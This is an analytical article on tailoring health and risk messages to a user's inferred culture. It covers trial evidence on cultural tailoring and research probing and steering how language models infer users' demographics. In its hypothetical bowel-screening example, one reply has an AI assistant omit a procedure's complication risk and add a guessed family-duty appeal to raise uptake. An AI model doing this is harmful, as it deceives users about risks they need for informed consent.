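# Tailoring Health and Risk Messages to a User's Inferred Culture: When It Becomes Manipulation

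## What it means to fit a health message to someone's culture

Cultural tailoring means adapting a message to the values, beliefs, norms or practices of a cultural group. Health workers have done it since at least the 1990s, mostly to encourage cancer screening, HIV testing or healthier eating in groups that general campaigns reach poorly. A team used to spend months producing a leaflet or video, and usually everyone in the group got the same one. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can write a version for one person in seconds. If the person has never mentioned their culture, the assistant can still tailor the message by guessing it from their name, their dialect or the subject of their question.

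Fitting a health message to someone's culture may improve the advice. It may also push the person towards a medical decision in a way they cannot see. At some point this becomes manipulation, which roughly means influence that wrongs a person in how they make decisions, without coercing them. Philosophers disagree about what makes such influence wrong.

### Targeting and tailoring

Targeting gives everyone in a group the same version of a message. In February 2026, for example, the British Islamic Medical Association (BIMA) announced three short videos, made with England's National Health Service (NHS), on staying well during Ramadan, the month in which Muslims fast from dawn to sunset. Every viewer sees the same three videos, which cover medication, sleep, drinking enough and vaccination (BIMA, 2026).

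Tailoring fits a message to one person, using information about that person. *Cultural tailoring for mammography and fruit and vegetable intake* reports a randomised trial of tailoring with 1,227 lower-income African-American women from ten urban public health centres. Every woman outside the control group received a series of six health magazines with content fitted to her individually. Kreuter and McClure (2004) describe three versions of the magazines in *The Role of Culture in Health Communication*. The first was based on a woman's scores on psychological measures taken from theories of behaviour change. The second was based on her scores for spirituality, collectivism (putting the group's needs before one's own), racial pride and attitude to time, and the third combined both methods. Only the second and third versions were culturally tailored, because they used the cultural scores.

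Cultural tailoring can also address a whole group, as the Ramadan videos do. Researchers use the term loosely. *Cultural Tailoring and Targeting of Messages*, a systematic review of 63 American studies published from 2010 to 2020, found that 86% described their work as cultural tailoring. When the reviewers coded what the studies had done, only 25% had purely tailored their messages to individuals. Another 31% mixed tailoring with targeting, and the rest had targeted a group. Much of the research called cultural tailoring is therefore about group messages and may not apply to software that adapts to a single user.

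### Surface and deep tailoring

A message can fit a culture in its appearance or in its argument. *Cultural sensitivity in public health* (Resnicow et al., 1999) calls these surface structure and deep structure. Surface tailoring changes features such as the people, places, language, music, food and clothing in a message. Deep tailoring builds the message on the values, norms or religious beliefs that shape a group's health behavior. Resnicow and colleagues expected surface features to make an audience more receptive to a message, and deep features to make the message matter to them.

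*Smart Walk*, a smartphone exercise programme for African American women with obesity, used both surface and deep cultural tailoring (Joseph, Todd and colleagues, 2023). For surface tailoring, it used pictures of African American women exercising and had a woman from the local community present the weekly videos. The deep tailoring addressed an ethic of caring for others, worries about how exercise affects hair, norms about body shape, and racial pride.

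An older experiment, described by Kreuter and McClure, separates surface from deep tailoring more clearly. Researchers showed each of 100 Black women at a Milwaukee clinic one of three videos about HIV testing. A Black man narrated the first, and a Black woman read the same script in the second, so these two differed only on the surface. In the third, the same woman gave the same information and added that a woman who goes untested puts her family at risk of losing her. That addition is deep tailoring because it gives the viewer a reason to act that the researchers chose based on who they took her to be.

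Some adaptations are hard to classify as surface or deep. In *Achieving cultural appropriateness in health promotion programs*, Kreuter, Lukwago and colleagues (2003) used finer categories, including evidence about the group itself, such as telling Black readers that colorectal cancer is more common among Black Americans than among White Americans. Joseph and colleagues counted such statistics as surface tailoring, although choosing one fact over another changes the message's argument, even if every fact is true.

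Deep tailoring also requires more knowledge of the audience, and the research on it is limited. About three quarters of the studies in *Cultural Tailoring and Targeting of Messages* adapted design features such as pictures, while just over a quarter drew on deep cultural values. Only one of the 63 studies defined culture directly, and many used race or ethnicity in its place. Kreuter and McClure had criticized this practice years earlier. In their account, culture is a system of meaning that people learn, share and keep changing, and a racial or ethnic category is at best a crude proxy for it.

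### Why communicators began to do this

The main reason for fitting health messages to culture was unequal uptake, where uptake means taking a test or vaccine rather than just saying one intends to. Scotland invited 1.9 million people aged 50 to 74 to do a home bowel screening test in the two years to April 2024, and 66% returned the kit. Public Health Scotland's *Scottish bowel screening uptake statistics by race and ethnicity* (2025) puts the figure at 42.2% for people of Bangladeshi background and 70.8% for those it labels "White: Other British". These numbers are approximate because the screening programme does not record ethnicity, so the statisticians had to take it from other health records. They could not find the ethnicity of 6% of those invited, and only 27.7% of that group returned a kit.

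A gap like this does not prove that the leaflets were at fault. Cancer Research UK lists ethnic minorities and some religious groups, including Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs, as less likely to take part, but it also lists men, smokers, people with disabilities and people in deprived areas. Participation also varies with age: in England, 56.2% of 54-year-olds took part in 2024–25, against 73.5% of people aged 70 to 74, according to NHS England's *NHS urges people in their 50s to return bowel screening kits* (2026). Forgetting to send the kit back has little to do with culture, but a better message could plausibly lower some of the barriers that Cancer Research UK describes, such as the mistaken belief that the test is for people with symptoms, or information in a language the reader does not know well.

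Communicators also had reason to think that minority audiences felt left out. In an American telephone survey from the 1990s, which Kreuter and McClure cite, 71% of African Americans felt that most media aimed their health coverage at a mainly White audience, and 74% that the media ran too few stories on the illnesses most likely to affect Black people. A message written for the majority already fits the majority's culture, but its writers may not notice because they share that culture.

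Work on vaccination uses similar reasoning. *Case of Paradoxical Cultural Sensitivity*, a study of online material in Israel about the human papillomavirus vaccine, gives the usual case that adapting such material to a culture raises awareness of the recommended behaviour, improves decision making and makes messages more persuasive. The last two goals differ, because information helps people choose, whatever they decide, while persuasion aims at a particular belief or choice. A campaign planner who is sure that everyone should take a screening test has little reason to separate these goals, since success at either looks the same in the uptake figures. But Cancer Research UK, which wants more people screened, also describes taking part as an individual choice. On that view, a leaflet has not failed if a reader understands the test and declines it.

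Not every message needs cultural tailoring. In *Cultural Sensitivity and Cultural Tailoring*, Griffith, Efird and colleagues (2024) review two decades of the practice and discuss when it is useful and when it may be unnecessary or inappropriate.

### What changes with an AI assistant

Researchers have already used AI to produce the older kind of tailored message, which has fixed wording and a declared audience. *Disseminating Health Prevention Programs Using AI-Crafted, Culturally Tailored Ads* concerns health advertisements for Somali American adolescents. A parent or a community group can read such an advertisement and object to it.

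An assistant composes each reply afresh for the person it is talking to, so nobody reviews the wording beforehand and the same reply may never appear again. Some assistants also carry information over from earlier conversations, so a remark about dinner can affect an answer about medicine months later. The adaptation can also rest on a guess that nobody sees. A leaflet with a mosque on the cover makes its intended audience clear, and a reader who dislikes the assumption can put it down. But a user who receives one reply from an assistant has no other version to compare it with, and cannot tell which parts a different user would also have received.

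It matters, then, where the system got its information. There are three sources:

- What the user says. Someone who writes "I'm fasting for Ramadan" has put that fact into the conversation for the assistant to use.
- What the user asked the system to remember. Someone may have told the assistant last year to take prayer times into account whenever it suggests an appointment.
- What the system infers. From cues such as a name, a dialect or a topic, it may conclude that the user is Muslim, or South Asian, or close to their parents. A cultural identity that the system has guessed and the user has not stated is an inferred culture.

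Memory blurs the line between what a user said and what the system inferred. Suppose a user once asked for a halal recipe and the system saved a note of it without being asked. The user did make that request, but it is an inference that the user is Muslim, since they may have been cooking for a friend. It is also an inference that religion should affect an answer about cancer screening.

Traditional tailoring mostly avoided this problem because researchers asked people about their values. The women in the magazine trial, for example, answered questions before anyone wrote messages based on their answers. An assistant could ask too, but it can also reply without asking.

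### The screening example

Suppose a 52-year-old asks an AI assistant whether a bowel cancer test can wait until after a month of fasting. The user doesn't mention religion or ethnicity. Ramadan is the most likely explanation, but other religions have long fasts, and some people fast to lose weight.

In *Cancer screening utilization among insured beneficiaries in Saudi Arabia, 2023–2024*, Alloghbi (2026) found that bowel screening counts in April, around Ramadan and the Eid holiday that ends it, were about 32% below what the overall trend predicted. The data cover only two years and cannot show whether patients put the test off or clinics closed for the holiday, but in either case the calendar affects when people get screened.

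A good answer depends on which test the user means. In England the NHS posts a free kit every two years to everyone aged 50 to 74. The user collects a tiny stool sample with a plastic stick and sends it back, and a laboratory checks it for blood. The user doesn't have to swallow anything, so they can do the test while fasting. The kit is for people without symptoms, and NHS England tells anyone worried about possible symptoms to speak to a doctor rather than wait for the next test.

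If the laboratory finds blood, the usual next step is a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. This does affect the fast, because the patient must first empty the bowel by drinking a strong laxative in one to four litres of water, according to Islamic Portal's religious ruling *Colonoscopy breaks the fast*. The ruling holds that someone whose colonoscopy cannot be delayed should not fast that day and should make the day up later. *Ramadan intermittent fasting for patients with gastrointestinal and hepatobiliary diseases* (Usman, Javed and colleagues, 2025) explains that Islamic law also exempts people from fasting if it would harm their health. It advises doctors to weigh risks and benefits together with the patient and to respect the patient's religious reasons. The main risks of colonoscopy itself are a small chance of bleeding or of a tear in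 the bowel wall.

The assistant could answer in four ways.

- Reply 1 is generic. It explains that the home kit need not wait, that symptoms call for a doctor now, and that blood in the sample usually leads to a colonoscopy. It describes the bowel preparation and the small risk of complications. Anyone asking about a delay would get the same text.
- Reply 2 gives the same facts and fits the preparation around the fast. It points out that the kit involves no food or drink, and that the laxative would break a fast that forbids drinking by day. If a colonoscopy proves necessary, the user should tell the clinic about the fast and ask whether the date can safely move.
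- Reply 3 is Reply 2 with an appeal to family duty: "Your family relies on you, and looking after your health is part of looking after them." The system adds the line because it has guessed the user's background and expects people of that background to respond to it.
- Reply 4 is Reply 3 without the risk of complications. The system leaves the risk out because it predicts that users like this one would be put off.

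Because the user mentioned a fast, Reply 2 can say "if your fast rules out drinking" without guessing the user's identity or naming a religion. Reply 3 depends on a guess, since the user never mentioned a family. Its appeal closely resembles the one in the Milwaukee video and may well be true.

The prediction behind Reply 4 also has some basis. Cancer Research UK reports that about one in four people with a positive home test in England and Scotland did not attend the follow-up colonoscopy. It names anxiety about the procedure as a possible barrier and says such barriers are more common or persistent among some groups, including ethnic minorities. A system built to raise attendance could learn that mentioning a torn bowel does not help. Every sentence in Reply 4 is true, and a user who goes for the test after reading it may live longer.

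In this series, help might become manipulation when the system acts on a guess without disclosing it, when it chooses a reason for its likely effect on this particular user, or only when it withholds a fact the user would want before agreeing to the procedure. Where that happens might also depend on whether the family appeal matches something the user really cares about, which is unknown because the user was never asked.

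## What culturally tailored messages achieve

On average, a culturally tailored health message persuades slightly more people than a different message or none. Most studies change several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of that gain is due to culture. The trials that come closest to changing only the cultural part have mostly found small extra effects or none, and few of them checked whether people later got tested or vaccinated.

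### The average effect

The averages come from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. *Does tailoring matter?* (2007) pooled 57 studies of printed health material tailored to individual readers, with 58,454 participants. The studies tailored the material to factors such as a reader's behaviour, demographic details or scores on measures based on psychological theories, so the result concerns tailoring in general. The average correlation (r) between tailoring and health behaviour was .074, where 0 would mean that tailoring made no difference and 1 that it completely determined who changed their behaviour.

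The best-known figure for cultural tailoring comes from a 2016 meta-analysis, *Effects of Cultural Tailoring on Persuasion in Cancer Communication*. Across 58 experimental comparisons from 36 articles, with 30,006 participants, the average effect on persuasion, a broader outcome than uptake, was r = .120. Deep tailoring did significantly better than surface tailoring, which in this analysis included language, diet and risk statistics.

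If two groups of equal size receive different messages and half of all the people in the study act, an r of .12 means that about 56 in 100 people act in the tailored group and 44 in 100 in the other. The same r means a smaller gap when the action is rare or very common. The gap is 2r√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who act across both groups. The table applies this formula to three values of p, including the 66% of people who returned their bowel screening kit in Scotland.

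| Share of everyone who acts | r = .074: people acting per 100, tailored v other | r = .12: people acting per 100, tailored v other |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.2 v 7.8 | 13.6 v 6.4 |
| 50% | 53.7 v 46.3 | 56.0 v 44.0 |
| 66% | 69.5 v 62.5 | 71.7 v 60.3 |

The conversion is only a rough guide when a study measured attitudes on a scale, because such a study has no count of people who acted.

Small gaps matter to a national programme, because one per cent of the people Scotland invited for bowel screening is 19,000 people. But tailoring is unlikely to change the decision of any one user talking to an assistant. Even with a 12-point gap, it changes the decision of about one person in eight, and the other seven would have done the same anyway.

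*Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA* summarises a 2010 meta-analysis by Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi of 88 studies of computer-tailored advice, with 106,243 participants. Among women who received tailored advice, 56% kept up regular mammograms, compared with 50% in the comparison groups. Whether the advice came in print, by automated phone call or on a computer made no significant difference.

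*Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes*, a meta-analysis of more than 700 studies, found that messages persuade better on average when they match people's values, personality or other motives, but that the performance of matched messages varied substantially. Culture may affect which kind of appeal works. *The Influence of affective and cognitive appeals on persuasion outcomes* (Ng, See and Cheung, 2025) pooled 133 samples from 22 countries and found that emotional appeals did better, relative to factual ones, in more collectivist cultures. This gives some support to the hunch behind Reply 3 in the screening example, where the assistant adds an appeal to family duty. But the finding is about differences between cultures, so it doesn't show how the particular person the assistant is talking to will respond.

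### Which comparison isolates culture

To find out what culture adds, researchers need to randomly assign people to messages that have the same facts, length and format and differ only in the cultural element. Many studies instead compare a tailored programme with no programme. If the tailored group does better, the improvement may come from the cultural content, the facts about the disease, the reminders, or the attention from a friendly research team. *Does tailoring matter?* reports that the type of comparison was one of the factors that significantly changed the size of the effect.

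Newer meta-analyses don't always solve this problem. *Improving cervical cancer screening uptake through theory-informed education*, from 2026, covers education for women in rural and underserved communities. It includes programmes based on a theory of behaviour as well as culturally tailored ones, and compares them with usual care, minimal information or nothing, so we can't credit a gain to cultural tailoring. *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity*, a meta-analysis of computer-tailored exercise advice, handles the problem better. It separates the nine studies that compared tailored messages with general ones from the ten that compared tailored messages with no messages.

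The most sceptical review, *Culturally adapting internet- and mobile-based health promotion interventions* (Balci, Spanhel and colleagues, 2022), covered 13 randomised trials with 10,747 participants. Each trial tested an online or phone programme that researchers had adapted for a new population, such as an American text-message service for smokers rewritten for China. Compared with other active support, the adapted programmes had an average effect of 0.10 standard deviations in the short term and 0.20 in the long term, and both estimates were compatible with no effect. Only the programmes for physical activity showed a clear benefit (0.48 standard deviations), and that figure comes from only three trials with 296 people. The reviewers concluded that they could not yet recommend adaptation, given the work it takes.

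However, the control group did not receive the original, unadapted programme in any of the 13 trials. Some people in the control groups got a fitness tracker or messages about other health topics, and others waited their turn. The review therefore shows that adapted programmes have no reliable advantage over these alternatives, but it cannot show whether adapting a programme improved it. Nine of the 13 programmes also made only surface changes, so the review provides little evidence about deep tailoring. Balci and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

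Even a trial with the right comparison groups can mix cultural tailoring with extra information. *Interventions for COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* describes a 2022 trial by Lieu and colleagues among 8,287 older Black and Latino adults. One group got usual care, another got messages from their doctor about COVID-19 vaccination, and a third got similar messages with culturally tailored additions. The tailored messages added that the vaccine was free, that immigration status didn't matter and that the clinic never shared personal information with outside agencies. These facts would help anyone who was short of money or afraid of immigration officials, whatever their culture. Likewise, the added information about the laxative in Reply 2 of the screening example would help anyone who is fasting.

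Griffith and colleagues also criticise the field for weak internal validity, meaning that the studies' designs give weak support to conclusions about cause.

### Hepatitis B tests in Rotterdam

*Cultural tailoring for the promotion of Hepatitis B screening in Turkish Dutch* (van der Veen, de Zwart and colleagues, 2010) describes a trial in the Netherlands designed to separate the cultural part of a message from the rest. Hepatitis B can infect the liver for years without symptoms and lead to liver cancer. About 0.2% of the Dutch population has a chronic infection, compared with 2.6% to 4.8% of the country's Turkish-born residents. The researchers planned to invite every Turkish-born resident of Rotterdam aged 16 to 40 to a website, in Dutch or Turkish, and offer them a free blood test.

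The researchers randomly assigned each household to one of three versions of the site:

- The generic version gave standard information about hepatitis B.
- The behavioural version fitted its information to the visitor's answers about their knowledge, their attitude to testing and the support they expected from family.
- The cultural version did the same and added cultural material.

*Development of a culturally tailored internet intervention* describes the surface and deep tailoring in the cultural version. For surface tailoring, the developers made different page designs and peer stories for subgroups such as young women. For deep tailoring, they drew on religious feelings of responsibility, strong family values and the community's rules about health and disease. They also addressed distrust of Dutch health care and the association of the test with sex.

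The behavioural and cultural versions differ in nearly the same way as Reply 2 and Reply 3, except that visitors to the site answered questions about their beliefs before they saw any tailored text.

*Cultural tailoring to promote hepatitis B screening in Turkish Dutch* (van der Veen, van Empelen and colleagues, 2014) compared generic, behavioural and cultural messages. The researchers expected 20% of the generic group, 35% of the behavioural group and 45% of the cultural group to take the test. The actual figures were 46%, 44% and 44%. The cultural version improved several of the beliefs and attitudes that the researchers thought would lead people to get tested, and it improved them more than the behavioural version did. This made no visible difference to how many people took the test.

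One reason may be that people who logged in to the site after reading a letter about hepatitis B were already willing to have a free test and needed only plain information. The researchers had hoped that 60% of the people they invited would visit, but only 15% (1,512 of 10,069) logged in. The generic group's result fits this explanation, since it was more than double what the researchers had expected. A user who asks an AI assistant about cancer screening resembles these visitors more than the 85% who never logged in.

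The trial was also smaller than planned. With about 500 visitors to each version, chance could hide a true difference of around six percentage points. The result is strong evidence against the ten-point gain the researchers expected from the cultural material, but a gain of three or four points remains possible.

An American trial on the same disease had a much better result. *Effect of a Liver Cancer Education Program on Hepatitis B Screening* found that Asian Americans around Baltimore and Washington who took part in a culturally integrated programme had more than five times the control group's odds of getting tested. The programme had several components, so the trial can't show which made the difference. The result suggests that a whole programme can increase testing much more than a change of wording can.

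### Doctors' videos about COVID-19

Two large American trials tested whether a message works better when it comes from a doctor of the viewer's own race or ethnicity. For *Comparison of Knowledge and Information-Seeking Behavior After General COVID-19 Public Health Messages*, Alsan, Stanford and colleagues recruited 14,267 Black and Latinx adults online in May 2020. Participants watched three short videos in which doctors explained the symptoms of COVID-19 and how to avoid catching it. They were randomly assigned to see doctors who shared their race or ethnicity or doctors who didn't. The scripts were the same, so the trial cleanly tested one kind of surface tailoring.

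Watching any of the videos raised the share of people who answered every knowledge question correctly from 72.7% to 80.3%. Matching the doctor to the viewer did not raise it further, but it did lead Black participants to ask for slightly more links to further information, an average of 3.57 out of ten with a Black doctor compared with 3.29 with another doctor. Latinx participants showed no such difference.

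Some of the videos also had tailored content. In one version, a doctor acknowledged that the health system treats Black patients unequally, or that some Latinx patients avoid care because they fear deportation. Neither statement changed what viewers knew or how many links they asked for. In another version, doctors cited a survey in which eight in ten Americans said that a Black or Latinx person in a mask was protecting their community. Viewers who had expected a lower figure changed their minds about how others saw them, but they didn't ask for more information as a result.

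Most participants in the first trial already knew the answers, which left little room for tailoring to improve their scores. *Effect of Physician-Delivered COVID-19 Public Health Messages and Messages Acknowledging Racial Inequity* (Torres, Ogbu-Nwobodo and colleagues, 2021) reports a second trial, which used a harder knowledge test with 18,223 Black and White adults who had no college degree. The control group also watched three videos by doctors, on exercise, sugar and sleep, so attention from a doctor could not explain the results. The researchers varied the doctor's race, whether participants first heard an American Medical Association statement on racism or one on drug prices, and whether the doctor said that COVID-19 was hitting Black Americans harder.

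Again the COVID-19 videos worked, but tailoring them made no difference to what people knew or how much information they sought. Participants also named the most they would pay for good masks, in a draw that used real money and rewarded honest answers. The COVID-19 videos raised the average from $14.07 to $14.58, and none of the cultural variations changed it further.

A few days later the researchers asked about 6,000 of the participants how often they wore masks, washed their hands and kept their distance. Black participants who had heard the figures on racial disparities reported slightly less protective behaviour than those who hadn't. This may be chance, since it is one result among dozens and the researchers lost touch with about half of those they tried to contact again, but race-targeted messages can backfire.

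### An AI presenter in Delhi

Generated video lets researchers change a presenter's apparent culture while keeping almost everything else the same. In *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos*, Rani, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried this with 434 women in a low-income district of Delhi, many of whom could read little. The researchers interviewed local health workers to identify common false beliefs about women's health, and chose ten, including that vaccines cause infertility and that childlessness is a curse. They then generated a twelve-minute Hindi video correcting all ten.

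The video had two versions with the same script and running time. In one, the presenter looked like a health worker from the women's community and introduced herself as Ganga Devi. In the other, which the researchers call neutral, she looked Western and was called Amy. In both, the presenter said at the start that she was an artificial health assistant. A control group answered questions without seeing a video.

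An interviewer asked each woman about five of the beliefs before and after the video. The researchers turned the answers into a score from −1 (full agreement with the false beliefs) to +1 (full rejection). Women who saw Ganga Devi gained 0.121 on average, and women who saw Amy gained 0.064. Moving one step toward rejection on one question's five-point scale raises the score by 0.1, so the matched presenter added about half a step on one question. After adjusting for a difference in starting scores, the researchers estimated her advantage at 0.099, which was statistically significant.

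The paper reports a larger headline figure, a 30% reduction in belief in misinformation from the matched video. This comes from comparing the women's scores after the video with the control group's. But the women who saw Ganga Devi already scored 0.164 higher than the control group before watching, and that initial difference accounts for more than half of the final gap. Measured from their own starting point, they moved about 15% of the way to fully rejecting the false beliefs, and the women who saw Amy moved about 7%.

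The advantage was gone after two weeks, when the women who had seen Amy scored slightly higher after adjustment. After three weeks it was back, and larger than at first (0.129). A lasting effect would not normally vanish and return within a week, and a woman's scores in different sessions were only weakly correlated (.24), so some of this movement is probably noise. Both video groups still scored higher after three weeks than before watching, but the researchers didn't question the control group again, so repeated questioning could account for part of the gain.

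The effect also did not extend to claims that the video covered but the interviewer had not asked about beforehand. On these, the matched and unmatched groups did not differ reliably. After the researchers adjusted for each woman's starting score, neither video group did better than the women who had seen no video. Viewers may have learned from the first round of questions what to listen for, in which case they learned less from the video than the main result implies.

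Calling Amy neutral is also a problem, because she is better described as a mismatched presenter. On the automated measure the researchers used for how faithfully a video reflects the target culture, the Ganga Devi version scored 80% and the Amy version 10.8%. Perhaps the women trusted Ganga Devi more because she looked like one of them. Or perhaps they were put off by a Western-looking woman lecturing them in Hindi about menstruation and infertility, and a video with no visible presenter would have done as well as Ganga Devi. A third version, with a voice speaking over drawings, could have helped distinguish between these explanations. In the researchers' favour, none of the women described the presenter as foreign.

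The largest differences were on beliefs that families and neighbours enforce. After three weeks the matched presenter's advantage was 0.192 on these beliefs and 0.041 on gaps in medical knowledge, such as what a vaccine does. Rani and colleagues suggest that people treat a familiar face as evidence of what their own community believes. If so, changing the presenter can have some of the effects of deep tailoring, and the line between surface and deep tailoring is less clear than the theory implies. However, the research team sorted the beliefs into the two groups themselves, and the women could have influenced one another because they watched the video together.

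The interviews are relevant to whether such influence can be manipulative. The women who saw Ganga Devi did not report feeling more personally addressed than the women who saw Amy, and none seemed to know that another version existed. If the effect is real, it worked on people who did not notice the tailoring. About half of the women also thought the presenter was a real person, although she had said plainly at the start of the video that she was artificial.

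### From intention to uptake

None of the COVID-19 or Delhi results shows that anyone took a test or vaccine. Many trials measure only an earlier step, such as attention or intention. In *Evaluation of online videos to engage viewers and support decision-making*, for example, viewers had 1.89 times the odds of watching a vaccine video to the end if they were of the same race as the doctor. In *The importance of cultural tailoring of communicators and media outlets*, Habib, Yousuf and colleagues (2023) tested tailored communicators in a Dutch flu campaign by asking 1,226 people how willing they were to be vaccinated. Such measures are cheap and quick, but they can mislead. If the Rotterdam researchers had measured only attitudes, they would have reported that cultural tailoring worked.

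*Digital Intervention (MiVacunaLA 2.0) to Promote COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance Among Hispanic Children* (Blanco, Klomhaus et al., 2026) reports a Los Angeles trial that examined vaccine uptake. It recruited 254 parents and caregivers, about nine in ten of them Hispanic. For four weeks, half the participants received three messages a week with links to videos, reading and infographics in English or Spanish. They could also ask a doctor questions on a discussion board and watch other parents explain why they had vaccinated their children. The other half received messages counting down the days until their turn to receive the program.

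The researchers wrote the material mainly for families with children aged 5 to 11. The share of these families who reported a vaccinated child rose from 22.4% to 50.7% in the programme group and from 19.5% to 34.5% in the waiting group. The programme's advantage was 13.3 percentage points, but the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a gain of 26 points. Across children of all ages the advantage was 7.5 points, which chance could explain.

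The researchers relied on parents' reports rather than medical records, partly because families worried about their immigration status may be reluctant to hand records over. Parents who have just spent a month with a pro-vaccine programme may overstate what they did. Even if every report was accurate, the trial compared the culturally tailored programme only with waiting, so a plain programme with the same reminders and access to a doctor might have done as well.

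A smaller trial casts doubt on whether tailored messages work because they match the recipient's culture. In *Narrative Reminder Recall to Improve Pediatric Influenza Vaccination* (2026), researchers texted caregivers stories about Black families to encourage them to vaccinate their young children against flu. Their children were 63% more likely to be vaccinated than children whose families got usual care, though the true figure could be as low as 1%. But only 39% of the 198 caregivers in the trial were Black, and 44% were Hispanic. Since most caregivers did not match the families in the stories, a good story or a timely reminder may have mattered more than the culture it showed.

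The evidence that tailoring raises uptake is therefore strongest for whole programmes, in groups with low uptake, compared with usual care or nothing. Much of what works seems to be practical help. *A Systematic Review of Behaviour Change Techniques within Interventions* examined 23 studies of efforts to raise vaccination among ethnic minorities. The most effective efforts were based in the community, with local clinics and free vaccines. County Health Rankings' *Culturally adapted health care* rates the evidence as strong that adapted care improves health and increases cancer screening, but the services it covers include bilingual health workers as well as messages. An AI assistant can supply some of this help, such as an explanation in the user's own language or the address of a clinic, without appealing to the user's culture.

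There is much less evidence that a cultural appeal raises uptake more than a clear message with the same facts. An assistant makes that comparison when it chooses between Reply 2 and Reply 3, and in Rotterdam the cultural material made no measurable difference to uptake. The Rotterdam researchers also knew each person's country of birth from the city's population register, and participants in the American video trials stated their own race or ethnicity. An assistant that guesses a user's culture will sometimes guess wrong, so its average gains may be even smaller than the small ones in the meta-analyses.

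## How AI assistants infer a user's culture

*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) defines implicit personalization as a model inferring a user's background from cues in the text and tailoring its answer to fit. Experiments show clearly that these cues change answers. The evidence that models identify people's backgrounds correctly is much weaker, and some answers that seem to rest on a guess about culture may depend only on the topic.

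### From cue to answer

Jin and colleagues illustrate the process with the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests an American user, for whom a football is brown. If the user writes "colour", the likelier answer is black and white. The text reaches the answer by two routes:

```
              +--> meaning of the question --+
user's text --|                              |--> answer
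              +--> inferred background ------+
```

Implicit personalization occurs when the lower route makes a difference. As a formula:

P(answer | do) ≠ P(answer | do)

Here P stands for the probabilities of all the model's possible answers, and "do" means a researcher sets the inferred background without changing the question's meaning.

Nobody knows exactly where a large model stores the inferred background, so Jin and colleagues changed it indirectly by writing each of 1,650 questions in two versions, one with American words such as "metro" and one with British words such as "tube". They compared the answers from seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the pairs of answers scored between 0.83 and 0.85, and they concluded that all seven models personalize their answers.

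This method can't completely separate the two routes, because the two versions differ in their wording as well as in what they suggest about the user. The wording may have changed the answer directly, without any inference about who was asking. Researchers have to examine the model's internal activity to look for such an inference.

### Finding the guess inside the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict a user's group from these numbers. For each group, such as "Asian" or "Hispanic", the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. It then predicts the group with the highest total. If the predictions are accurate, the activations contain information about the user's group.

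Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, trained probes on the activations of three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They wrote training introductions in which a simulated user stated their age, gender, race or social class, or gave none of this information. After each introduction they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the race of this user is", and recorded the model's activations at that point. The probes learned to classify these introductions with 100% accuracy.

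The researchers then ran the probes on 14,000 simulated conversations. After an introduction, the user asked for advice six times, about food, drinks, hobbies or being teased by friends. Some conversations mentioned neutral things such as bread, and others mentioned things that people stereotypically associate with one group, such as miso soup with Asian people.

When the user had not stated a race, the probe for Gemma predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian content and 7.4% of neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. But when the user asked directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. The guess was more visible in responses to other requests. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama wrote a story about the user attending a festival "from my culture"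 and filled it with Korean street food and K-pop.

Stating an identity usually weakened the effect of stereotypes but did not always override them. In some conversations, the user stated one identity and then mentioned things associated with another. In Gemma, the stereotypes outweighed the stated identity for White users, non-binary users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. For these users, the probe predicted the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group 24% to 39% of the time. Llama's probe mostly predicted the stated identity, but it still predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations.

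These conversations contain far more stereotyped cues than most real ones, because the user gives six in a row. The researchers also inserted the sentence about the user's race each time they took a reading. That sentence may have led the model to make a guess it would not have made while answering an ordinary question.

### Changing the guess

A probe can find information in a model that has no effect on the model's answers. Researchers test for an effect by altering the activations and checking whether the answer changes, a method called steering. Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025) multiplied the probe's weights for a chosen group by a fixed number and added the result to the activations in some of the layers. They borrowed the method from a project that built a dashboard showing users a model's guesses about them.

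Steering worked well when the user had stated an identity that the stereotypes contradicted. By the end of the conversation, the model's most likely completion of the sentence about the user was the stated group in more than 77% of cases, and in all cases for many groups. The models also mentioned the stated group more often in their answers. Steering too hard reduced the answers to nothing but the group's name.

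The researchers had much less success when the user had not stated an identity. They steered the models towards "no information" to try to cancel the guess, but the answers to indirect requests then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Replacing a wrong guess with the right identity seems easier than stopping a model from guessing. That is a problem for someone like the user in the screening example, who has not stated an identity.

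In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Yan, Wu and Le compared models' activations on paired conversations, a method that doesn't require training a probe on stated identities. Both conversations in a pair covered the same topics, but only one included cues such as a mention of Kwanzaa. Each of the nine groups studied had 50 pairs. The researchers gave the conversations to five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and asked each model to recommend five films. In the strongest case, the size of the difference in activations had a correlation of 0.87 with how far the recommendations changed. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed all five models' recommendations, while cues associated with White users did not change any model's.

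Yan and colleagues then tested whether this internal difference affected the recommendations. They averaged the differences for a characteristic such as race to get a direction in the activations, and subtracted each activation's component along it. In conversations that hinted at both race and age, this cut the share of films associated with the hinted race by 12.8 percentage points in the model Qwen3-8B. Subtracting a random direction had almost no effect. Telling the model to ignore demographics generally worked less well, and in another model, Mistral, it sometimes moved the recommendations further towards the stereotype.

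To get the 12.8-point reduction, the researchers subtracted five times the amount needed to remove the direction, which pushed the activations well past neutral. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 points. In 18 tests on conversations with two kinds of cue, the researchers tried to reduce the influence of one without changing the influence of the other. They significantly reduced the target cue's influence in seven tests, and the other cue's influence stayed unchanged in only three of those seven.

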